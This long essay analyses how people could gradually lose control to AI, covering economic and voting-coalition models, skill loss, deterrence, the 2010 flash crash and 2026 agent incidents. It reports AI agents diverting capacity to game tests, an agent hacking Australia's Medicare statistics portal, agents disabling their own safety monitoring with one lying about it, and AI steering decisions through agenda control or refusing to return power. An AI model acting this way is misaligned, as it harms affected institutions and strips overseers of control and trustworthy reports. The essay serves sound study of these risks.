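*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models a related problem among firms. Each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a score from a task the owner never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem, so it diverts some capacity to that task. In the basic model, the owner knows this but can't prevent it. A loss that hits every firm and worker becomes more likely as the total capacity diverted by the agents increases.

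If there are many independent agents, prices partly restrain them. When AI does a smaller amount of useful work, firms want to hire fewer people. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and gives the agents a stronger reason to do it. The risk of a common loss has the opposite effect, because a loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores.

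Pinter then lets one controller direct the AI of several firms and maximise their combined profits and scores. This controller is large enough to notice that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion cheaper for it. It also notices that diversion puts all its clients at risk, which is a reason to divert less. Placing more firms under one controller increases diversion if

e·a < γℓ / (1 − ℓ)

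Here a is the capacity that does useful work, and e is the proportion of expected income that people lose for each extra unit of diversion. Workers receive a share ℓ of output, and output rises by γ% when useful AI work rises by 1%.

Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values. In one answer, agents would divert 2% of capacity if there were no common risk, diverting 10% would create a 1% chance of a common loss, and people would keep 90% of their income after such a loss. The paper's other values imply ℓ = 0.6 and γ = 0.1. The left side of the inequality is then about 0.01 and the right side is 0.15, so shared control increases diversion. The first row of the next table is Pinter's own result, and the other rows come from putting the same values into the paper's formula for shared control.

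| Who directs the firms' AI | Share of capacity diverted |
|---|---|
| Many independent agents | 2% |
| Ten equal controllers | 5% |
| Four equal controllers | 10% |
| One controller | 45% |

These percentages rest on an AI model's guesses, so they are not a forecast. The increase also depends on firms still needing workers. If labour's share fell to zero, there would be no wages to push down, and a shared controller would divert less than independent agents because it would still take the common loss into account. Pinter's model therefore doesn't establish that relying on one supplier is always worse, but it does show that the number of competing firms can be a poor guide to how the AI inside them behaves.

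Two organisations can also use the same model without having the same controller. Copies of one model in two rival armies might have no way to communicate, and each would have instructions to defeat the other. They could still both fail if they misread the same situation in the same way. Pinter leaves open whether AI agents would collude and how weaknesses shared across suppliers would affect the risk to everyone, and both questions apply directly to rival states.

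## How the end state compares with an open defection

In the two-actor model, if the rival copies an open defection, both actors end at full autonomy with half the power each, the same end state that ten rounds of small steps would have produced. If the rival can't or won't copy it, the defector ends with 88% of the power and the rival with 12%.

A defection that the other side doesn't copy is much worse for the balance of power, but in the model people lose less control. Only one actor's AI acts without approval, so people on each side lose 30 points of control, compared with 60 when both actors' AIs do. People in the weaker country still run their own affairs, although the stronger country may soon overrule them. So drift reaches "the same end" as a defection only if everyone copies the defection.

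In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, look at which groups can settle a decision, rather than giving control a single score. Such a score can't show how people lose their say or what they would need to get it back.

### Who can settle a decision

Their model builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a board of five that decides by majority, any four members can settle a vote, but three are enough, so the minimal coalitions have three members.

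Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The distribution shows whether many different groups can settle a decision or only a few. They also describe three ways people lose agency. An organisation can remove people from its decisions, admit AI to the groups that decide, or let AI control the agenda by choosing which options reach people.

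A five-member company board illustrates this (the example is mine). When all five members are human, there are ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. Suppose the company replaces one person at a time with an AI system that has a vote.

| AI members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
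| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each step replaces one person with an AI. The first removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, though it probably looks harmless, since four people can still outvote one AI. After the second, the three remaining people can still pass anything they all agree on. After the third, the AI members can decide alone, and the two remaining people can neither pass nor block a proposal without an AI vote.

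Only the composition of the coalitions has changed. There are still ten, each with three members, and every seat still belongs to six of them. Someone who checked only how widely power was spread among the board's seats would have noticed no change, much like the observer who watched power shares during the ten-round slide.

Removing people has a different effect. If the company cuts the board from five people to three, the minimal coalitions shrink to two members each, and there are three such coalitions. If it then cuts the board to one, that person decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state of this kind, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices.

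A board of five AI members would not have reached that end state, because any of ten groups of three could still settle a vote, but people would have no say. A defector that comes to dominate everyone resembles the board with one member, while four countries that gradually loosen oversight together may end up more like the board of five AI members, with power still divided but none of it held by people.

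### Choosing the options

AI can also determine the result without holding a seat. Suppose all five board members are people, and an AI system prepares the budget. It finds twelve workable versions and presents three, leaving out the one all five would have liked best. The members debate the three and vote freely. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

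Hiding options isn't always necessary. Suppose a five-member board sees all three possible budgets, A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B by 3 votes to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. If the board votes on two budgets and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which two it votes on first.

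| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |

An AI that schedules the votes can get any budget it wants if it knows the members' preferences and they vote sincerely. All ten minimal coalitions still consist of people, so by a count of seats, people would still have full control.

This trick works only when members disagree in a particular way, and members who noticed it could insist on a different order. Agenda control should therefore be easier to undo than the loss of three seats, but only for people who can work out alternatives themselves. The ministers in the twenty-year story hold every seat, but no official can write the budget that the AI left out.

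### Why people might not get control back

Boudreaux gives several reasons why a loss of control might be permanent rather than temporary. People may have lost the skills to take over and may depend on the AI. Removing it from so many institutions would be expensive, and the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back.

Skills can fade quickly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After they had worked with AI for twelve weeks, their detection rate for growths that can become cancerous was 21% lower when they worked without it. The study was small and doesn't show that the loss was permanent.

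*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a whole society could pass a point of no return. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn about both together, mostly to solve the case in front of them, and what they add to general knowledge mainly benefits others. If AI gives accurate advice about each case, people have less reason to learn, so they add less to general knowledge. Part of that knowledge also goes out of date every year because the world changes.

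In the model, next period's stock of general knowledge is

X′ = 1 / (1/(X + L) + c)

where X is the current stock, L is what people add by learning, and c measures how much the world changes. To take invented numbers, let c be 0.1 and let both X and L be 5. The stock then stays at 5. If AI halves what people learn, the stock drops to about 4.3 in the next period, and it would settle at 3.9 if they kept learning at the lower rate.

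People may not keep learning enough to maintain the stock of general knowledge, though. A doctor who knows less medicine gets less out of studying a patient's symptoms, so a smaller stock gives people even less reason to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the outcome depends on how strongly people respond to a fall in the reward for learning. If a 1% fall reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock shrinks but settles above zero. If it reduces effort by more than that, general knowledge dwindles to nothing once the stock falls below a minimum. More accurate AI raises that minimum, and beyond a certain accuracy no stock is large enough to survive.

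The remedy in the model is to suspend the AI's advice until people have rebuilt the stock, then permanently limit how accurate the advice may be. This works only if the stock is still above the minimum that applies without any AI. If society waits until the stock has fallen below that minimum, it won't recover even with the AI switched off.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, so nobody knows whether any real profession is close to such a threshold. They expect compulsory training, as in medicine, to make effort less responsive, which would prevent the trap. AI can also add to general knowledge, especially where a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs, and in the version of the model that includes this, the stock of knowledge never reaches zero. They assume, however, that people can use whatever AI discovers, and ministers with no experienced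 staff might not be able to.

Park and colleagues describe the loss of individual skill as nearly irreversible, because people need some skill in order to learn more. In their equation, someone with half of full skill relearns about 25 times as fast as someone with none. But because learning speeds up as skill returns, the equation also implies that if people stopped using AI altogether, going from no skill to half would take only about twice as long as going from half to nine-tenths. Staying off AI for that long would be harder, since people in the model have reason to delegate whenever the AI is better than they are.

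Christiano made a similar point about dependence to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. People may be uneasy about what AI systems are doing, but if nothing else can do the work nearly as efficiently, giving up the AI becomes a difficult coordination problem.

Removing AI also takes money and staff, and both may be scarce even at an early stage. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. A department that can't afford reviewers now would find it even harder to rebuild whole offices of them later.

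On the board with three AI members, the two people need at least one AI vote to win back a seat. Aligned AI would presumably provide it if the people it serves asked. *The Veto Variable* (Aaron Kingsley Clark, 2026) argues that good intentions may not be enough, because an AI that is certain of its goal has a reason to make people less likely to overrule it, even if the goal is their welfare. It could do this without hurting anyone, by being so helpful or persuasive that nobody ever used the veto. Clark accepts that an AI unsure of its goal could prefer to defer to people, and that people dispute how many systems treat their goals as settled. This obstacle therefore depends on how developers build the AI, whereas people can lose skills and become dependent on AI even if it obeys perfectly.

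### Comparing the two paths

The clearest contrast with symmetric drift is a defection that succeeds, since one that everyone copies is the same process at a higher speed.

| | Successful open defection | Symmetric drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | The defector's AI, or the few people it serves | Each actor's AI, or the few people it serves |
| How power is spread | One actor dominates | Shares stay roughly level |
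| Whether people can take it back | The winner could restore oversight without fearing a rival | Actors have to return together, and their experienced staff may be gone |
| Risk of war on the way | High once rivals notice | Low at each step, possibly high later |
| Time available | Perhaps months | Perhaps years |

Drift could be harder to reverse than an open defection. A country that switches to autonomous AI within a few months still has the officials who did the work before. If it then dominates the others, it could give those officials their authority back without losing ground to anyone. After twenty years of drift, many of the officials who once did the work have retired, and the first country to slow its decisions down falls behind the other three. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) predicts that states that slow down in such a world would rapidly fall behind economically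 and militarily.

Once one country has won, competition is no longer a reason to keep people out of decisions, but the other reasons remain. The winner's leaders might not want to restore human oversight, and people in the defeated countries would have no say. An AI that had won the contest for its country might also refuse to give up control.

Open defection is more likely to start a war than the ten-round slide, because it shifts power suddenly instead of in small steps. Suppose two equally strong countries know that a war would destroy half of their combined power and leave the winner with the rest. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect to end up with 25% of the original total. A country that expects to be left with 12% after its rival defects would do better to attack while the two are still equal. In the ten-round slide, no country's share falls below 45%, so none has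 this reason to fight. These numbers are illustrative, and a nuclear war could destroy far more than half.

Drift may only postpone the danger. Christiano told Filan that AI would by default end up running most of the armies that matter. He expected the world to drift off course if people didn't push back very hard, but thought a serious attempt to switch off misaligned systems could lead to violent conflict. He also expected change to speed up greatly, so a nuclear war that might otherwise be centuries away could come within a few years. Several AI-run armies would then have to get through crises that their governments barely had time to follow.

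A gradual process can also end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which society can't recover. This differs somewhat from the twenty-year story, in which everything keeps working but people stop making the decisions.

*What failure looks like* describes how people could lose control with or without a catastrophe. A war or a cyberattack could make some automated systems fail, and their failures could spread to others until people were unable to recover. Or leaders could one day give the army an order and find that it ignored them, with no earlier catastrophe to warn them. Any attempt to respond might run into the same problem.

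The extra time in the drift scenario helps only if people use it before they lose their skills, and there may be less of it than the scenario suggests. In 2021 Christiano guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. Even if four countries loosened oversight at exactly the same pace during those years, they could have hardly more time to react than after an open defection.

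### Whether rival AI powers would protect people

Divided power might nevertheless leave people better off than domination by one actor. Someone who is badly treated in one country may be able to move to another, which would be impossible under a single dominant power. People would also have several chances to keep or regain control. If the chance were 20% in each of the four countries, and independent, there would be a 59% chance of success in at least one. That advantage shrinks if all four rely on the same AI, and a country whose people succeeded would still have to survive among three that had not.

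Some writers expect AI systems to protect people in order to keep order among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer law to values* that people living among far more capable robots would be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They would have few skills to offer, so they would mostly need their hosts to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people, people could live comfortably on their savings, though not at the centre of events. *The case for AI property rights* adds that an AI which owns property has a reason not to let others seize people's property, because its own could be next.

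This argument is stronger with several powers than with one, because a single dominant AI has no equals to fear. *AI Rights for Human Safety* suggests how people and AI might reach such an arrangement. It models their relationship under today's law as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could benefit from many small deals, and each would then have something to lose by attacking. The same rights would also give AI more power over resources, so people would gain safety partly by giving up control.

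The law would hold only if breaking it were costly enough. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the objection that a sufficiently powerful AI would take someone's property whenever its value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Suppose a farm is worth 1,000 to an AI, and the farmer can produce only 50 with it. The law protects the farmer only if seizing the farm costs more than 950, including the cost of alarming other owners. The piece describes an earlier expectation that law would fail once AI became much stronger than people, but now finds Hanson's view somewhat more plausible.

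Other owners will be alarmed only if they think the same thing could happen to them. AI systems could agree on a rule that protected their own property and excluded people's, and such a rule might be quite stable, because AI systems and people are easy to tell apart. Powers that check each other can also settle their differences by taking from a third party. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others.

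## Why small shared steps go unanswered, and whether incidents change that

The extra time that drift allows helps little unless something prompts people to act. If one country openly hands its army to AI, its neighbours can see what happened and who did it. They haven't done the same, so they can object without condemning themselves.

Symmetric drift is hard for other countries to notice or protest. When a defence ministry raises the limit on what AI can spend on supplies without human approval, it changes an internal rule that no foreign government reads. If its neighbours find out, they also learn that all four countries made the same change within a year or so, which leaves no single country to accuse. A minister who complained would have to explain why their own ministry had done the same. Better monitoring could make the steps visible, but it would also show how common they are.

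### Three alarms

In the ten-round example, two actors take turns raising their autonomy by 0.1. Suppose an outside body can measure both levels exactly and must choose a rule for sounding an alarm.

| The alarm goes off when | One actor jumps from 0 to 1 | Ten rounds of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An actor leads the other by more than 0.2 | At once | Never, because no lead exceeds 0.1 |
| An actor raises its autonomy by more than 0.2 in one step | At once | Never, because every step is 0.1 |
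| An actor's autonomy reaches 0.5 | At once | In round five |

Rival armies and companies already tend to watch each other for sudden moves and for anyone getting ahead. Watching for these signs would reveal an open defection, but not a gradual loosening of human oversight by all of them together.

Making the lead alarm more sensitive doesn't help. If the threshold were 0.05, the alarm would go off in round one, when actor 1 has reached 0.1 and actor 2 is still at 0. But actor 2's natural response is to match actor 1, which turns off the alarm and completes the round, so the alarm would help drive the slide.

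The alarm at 0.5 does detect the slide, but rather late. When actor 1 reaches 0.5, actor 2 is at 0.4, and people on each side have already lost 27 of the 60 points of control they will eventually lose. Neither actor is an obvious culprit even then, because actor 2 will reach 0.5 with its next step. Each would also still gain about 2 points from another step, so the alarm gives them an occasion to negotiate, but neither has a reason to stop alone.

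This alarm also needs a number that everyone accepts, and no comparable figures exist for companies, let alone armies. If measurements can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the alarm could go off anywhere from round four to round six, and an actor that wanted to continue could usually find a reading below the threshold.

### Deterrence against a gradual loss

One well-known plan for keeping AI powers in check assumes that states can tell when a rival has gone too far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert interference and escalating to open cyberattacks or physical attacks if necessary. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

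The same strategy also describes control eroding through many small decisions to rely on AI, each sensible at the time. The threat of sabotage seems unlikely to prevent that. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and it must be able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened loss must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about losses.

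Symmetric drift fails the first of these conditions, because four countries could hand over one routine decision after another without crossing any line. It probably also fails on willingness, because a state that attacked its neighbour's data centre for letting AI write the budget would risk a similar attack on its own.

The purpose of the plan explains much of this gap. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the threat of sabotage as an effort to maintain some balance of power. If everyone loosens oversight together, the balance doesn't change, so the event that the threat was meant to prevent hasn't happened.

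Deterrence could still stop drift at one point. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They argue that a state doing this would alarm even its allies, because it might lose control of what its AI produced. This objection is to autonomy itself, so it applies even if no rival is ahead. A government that tolerated AI in its neighbour's tax office might well oppose AI that designs its own successors.

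MIRI doubts that anyone could enforce the line. AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so it would be hard at any particular moment to justify claiming that a rival had crossed it. There may also be little time between acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, and a decisive advantage. Some critics think fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years.

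They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive is enough. Courts likewise enforce vague words such as "reasonable". The argument is good when a state has to guess how much its rival will tolerate, but weaker when the state enforcing the line has gone just as far itself, since that state will prefer to interpret the line leniently.

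Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this difficulty to the same degree. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that with AI, a state could miss an important advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and commit sabotage for no reason. The more routine the steps are, the more often a vigilant state would mistake normal activity for a threat.

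Sabotage might not stop the process anyway. The MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. These were only a few games, but the result looks more like slow symmetric drift than a halt. MIRI prefers earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, around chip production and large concentrations of computing power.

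### Salami tactics and the self-torturer

People had trouble responding to small steps long before AI. Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s, claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their party. He compared this to slicing salami, according to *Salami Tactics* (2021).

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military threats, Schelling is sure that a child invented the method. A child who may not go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody minds, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about and goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Soon his parents ask only that he stay where they can see him.

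Schelling explains that every commitment has a threshold, usually an unclear one, below which nobody acts on it. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across its border. A state that wants the territory can therefore begin with an equally minor intrusion, which it calls an accident if anyone objects and treats as a precedent if nobody does.

That state and the child both know what they want. Symmetric drift may have no such plan behind it, and every government is in the position of both the child and the parent. This makes drift more innocent than salami tactics but also harder to resist, because a victim who suspects a plan at least starts to watch for the next step.

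Schelling adds that the tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. A country that can't defend every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable, much as someone without reliable tripwires might place a few booby traps at random.

In the two-actor model, a step of 0.1 gains an actor about 2 points. Such a trap would deter this step if every step carried a one-in-ten chance of a response that made the actor lose more than 20 points. But Actor 2 is about to take the same step, so it has little reason to set a trap that could catch it too. A reputation for unpredictable reactions is also dangerous between armies.

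The problem can arise without a rival. The philosopher Warren Quinn showed this with a thought experiment about a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay where he is or go up one setting for $10,000, but he may never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to go up. As White (2017) explains, by setting 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device switched off. Going up one setting a week, he would reach that point in a little over nineteen years, about as long as the ministers take to stop making decisions.

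Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, concluded that a reasonable plan can still bind someone who later prefers to depart from it, if the plan correctly anticipated how things would turn out. The self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. This takes some resolve, because if he stops at 300, the argument for 301 is as good as the argument for 300 was a week earlier. The alarm at 0.5 is similar because it compares autonomy with a fixed level instead of with last year's level.

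At the start of each week, the man may try out different settings before returning to his own, so he can feel how far he has come. Ministers who haven't prepared a budget without AI for fifteen years have no such comparison. A government could make one possible by having each ministry work without AI for a few days every year and recording what its staff could no longer do.

Such a trial would help if people can't notice the loss. In the two-actor model, though, the actors already know what they lose by taking each step and take it anyway, so better information wouldn't change their decision.

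### When people see the loss and accept it

Political scientists face a similar puzzle when elected governments gradually dismantle democracy. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask how such steps can add up to a catastrophe without the people they hurt reacting in time. In their model, a government that backslides takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to vote it out.

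They find that democracy is safe from this kind of backsliding when the opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. Otherwise it can fail in two ways. Under what they call populism, citizens like the government so much that they knowingly accept losing some of their power over it. Under polarisation, citizens oppose the government however good or bad the challenger is, so the government can stay in office only by backsliding. Citizens who want to keep their democracy therefore have to allow a more appealing government some security in office.

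Neither route depends on citizens failing to notice. The populist route has a fairly close parallel in symmetric drift, because people who enjoy cheaper goods and shorter queues may be quite willing to give up some oversight for them. The polarisation route may hold a lesson for critics of AI companies. If they would condemn a company however carefully it supervised its systems, careful supervision would not improve its reputation. This parallel is looser, because Luo and Przeworski's government wants to escape its citizens' control, whereas a ministry that loosens oversight may only want to save time.

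Research on real governments gives small steps a larger role. Haggard's *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* draws on sixteen cases and identifies three causes: polarisation, rulers' control of the legislature, and incremental abuses that divide and disorient the opposition. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democratic institutions and their defenders are prepared for violent takeovers and other obvious attacks, but have more difficulty with threats that use seemingly legal means. Changes in AI oversight usually look legal and are legal.

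Actors who object can also lose public support. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) considers a leader who packs a court and an opposition that responds with boycotts and street protests. If people blame the conflict rather than the court packing, the opposition loses support. An official who tried to make a point about human oversight by suspending the AI that pays everyone's pensions would probably lose support for the same reason.

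### Whether there will be time to respond

There is a reasonable case that people will manage to respond. The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* compares a gradual loss of power with a coup or an AI takeover. By the time a coup or takeover is apparent, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will fight any attempt to do so. A gradual loss gives people time to observe what is happening and understand it much better than anyone can now, and they could also have powerful AI to help them. The critique therefore concludes that much of the work on this problem could wait.

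The critic also expected coordination to be fairly easy, since few leaders would have to agree and governments can regulate AI companies. If everyone were about to lose power, they would all have an enormous incentive to prevent it. The critic added that if AI is aligned and makes better decisions than people do, insisting on human decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old make them.

Few actors have to agree, which makes conditional restraint easier because each has fewer rivals to watch. But the people who could stop the process are the ones who gain from the next step. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. A government that wanted to restrain those companies might also rely on them for tax revenue and weapons.

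AI advice has a similar limitation, because it helps only if somebody wants it. In the critic's best version of the opposing story, people take warnings as attacks on their status and ignore rigorous studies of how their AI misleads them. Those who take the danger seriously start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so they lose influence. The AI in that story is misaligned, but people have also ignored unwelcome advice from honest advisers.

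Waiting also has a cost that depends on how quickly people lose the ability to act. As a rough illustration, suppose that the strength of the evidence equals the level of autonomy, a, and that people's ability to respond equals 1 − a. If a good response requires both, we can multiply them:

a × (1 − a)

This gives 0.09 when autonomy is 0.1, rises to 0.25 at 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 at 0.9. Waiting helps until autonomy reaches 0.5, because people gain more from learning than they lose in ability, and hurts after that. If ability falls faster, for instance as (1 − a)³, the best time to act is when autonomy is 0.25. These formulas are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so a society that plans to wait for better evidence can't be sure it will stop waiting in time.

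### What the flash crash changed

An accident might give people a clear moment to respond, which a gradual loosening of oversight does not. It happens on a specific date, often has a culprit, and may give even people with the same bad habits a reason to act.

Automated trading had such an accident on 6 May 2010. The joint report by the American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces much of it to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, then rapidly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

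The Dow Jones index was soon down almost 1,000 points for the day. The Chicago exchange's system then paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. Some shares kept falling, and a few sold for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The SEC responded within five weeks by approving a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2012 it approved price bands to replace these pauses, along with lower thresholds for halting the whole market. Falls of 7% in the S&P 500 set off market-wide halts on four days in March 2020.

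Like the alarm at 0.5, these halts respond to a measured level, apply to everyone and don't require anybody to find a culprit first. They also give people a few minutes to think. But they measure price movements, not the share of trading that machines do or how closely people supervise them. A market in which machines made every decision would never trigger a halt if prices didn't move sharply. The halts also haven't stopped traders from getting faster.

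The SEC came closer to addressing oversight in November 2010, when it required brokers to check orders against limits under their own control before the orders reached an exchange. But it had proposed that rule in January, more than three months before the crash.

### The Medicare breach

In 2026, the accidents involved AI agents themselves. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one of the best documented cases, an agent broke into an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

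| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a shared inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of the breach |

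The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It took both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or anyone's personal information.

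An incident can't prompt a response until somebody looks for it and tells the people who could respond. The breach had an identifiable culprit and a victim that had done nothing similar, but almost nobody knew about it for months. OpenAI discovered it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and the Australian government heard nothing for 83 days. The warning then went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

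The government reacted strongly once it knew. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The same report said the incident might have affected three other government systems. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, also reports his complaint about the delay. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it now has more support for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

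Most of the response dealt with the incident itself. OpenAI's email described a security vulnerability in the portal, and Services Australia investigated and strengthened the portal, as it would have after any other tip-off. The prime minister wanted to be told sooner next time. These reactions were sensible, but they did not settle how much an agent without its usual safeguards should be able to do on the internet with no person watching. The planned law could settle that for Australia, but OpenAI and its main competitors are based elsewhere.

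Later cases involved oversight more directly. On 20 October OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI announced more monitoring the same month. This is a natural response to agents that evade it and may well catch the next one. But automated monitoring can increase without people approving any more of what agents do, and it can make a company more comfortable giving its agents longer tasks.

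As AI improves, incidents also become a poorer guide to how much it decides, because they reveal only the decisions that go wrong. Suppose AI makes 100,000 decisions a year for a government and one in 1,000 causes an incident, for a total of 100. A few years later it makes 500,000 decisions a year and one in 10,000 causes an incident, for a total of 50. The government can truthfully report that incidents have halved, although AI makes five times as many decisions. In the twenty-year story, the budgets are sound and the patrols run on time, so there may be very few incidents to investigate.

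A bad incident can still make it politically possible to adopt a rule that will remain in force when things are calmer. The trading halts of March 2020 followed thresholds that regulators had revised after a crash ten years earlier, so nobody had to negotiate them while prices were falling. The Australian government will have a similar opportunity in 2027 if its law covers what agents may do without approval as well as how soon a company must report a break-in.

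## Limits on autonomy that bind every actor

In the two-actor model, power shares depend only on the difference between the two levels of autonomy, so neither actor gains on the other whether both go to 1 or both stop at the same lower level. If they agreed on a limit of 0.3, each would go up to the limit and still have half the power. Each would lose 18 points of control instead of 60 and end with a payoff of 32 instead of −10.

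If one actor stopped at 0.3 while its rival went to 1, the actor that stopped would have only 20% of the power. Actors give up little under the limit because it binds both of them.

### Why rivals might refuse or cheat

This result assumes that autonomy adds equally to both actors' power, which isn't true if one has better AI. If the 2 in actor 1's exponent becomes a 3, actor 1 has 73% of the power when both set autonomy to 1, but only 57% when both limit it to 0.3. The control it keeps is worth more than the 16 points of share it loses, so in this example it should still accept the limit. But a leader that cared mainly about its share could correctly object that the limit helps its rival catch up.

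Actors may also have reached different levels by the time they negotiate. Suppose actor 1 is at 0.6 and actor 2 is at 0.4.

| Limit for both | Power shares | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60–40 | 30 and 10 |
| 0.4 | 50–50 | 26 and 26 |
| 0.3 | 50–50 | 32 and 32 |

A limit of 0.4 takes away actor 1's lead and restores only a little control, so actor 1 would rather keep things as they are. It does better under a limit of 0.3, so the stricter limit could be easier to agree on. If actor 1 expects the slide to continue to 1, it should accept either limit. All of this requires that actors can still return to a lower level.

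Some actors will stay outside any agreement. Suppose two equal members keep to a limit of 0.3 and an outsider with a tenth of a member's strength goes to 1. The outsider's share rises from 5% to 17%, and the members keep about 42% each, so they could probably tolerate that. An outsider as strong as each member would end up with 67%, and the members would soon abandon the limit. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, partly because it gets cheaper to build every year and more actors are trying to build it. The same trend could turn small outsiders into large ones.

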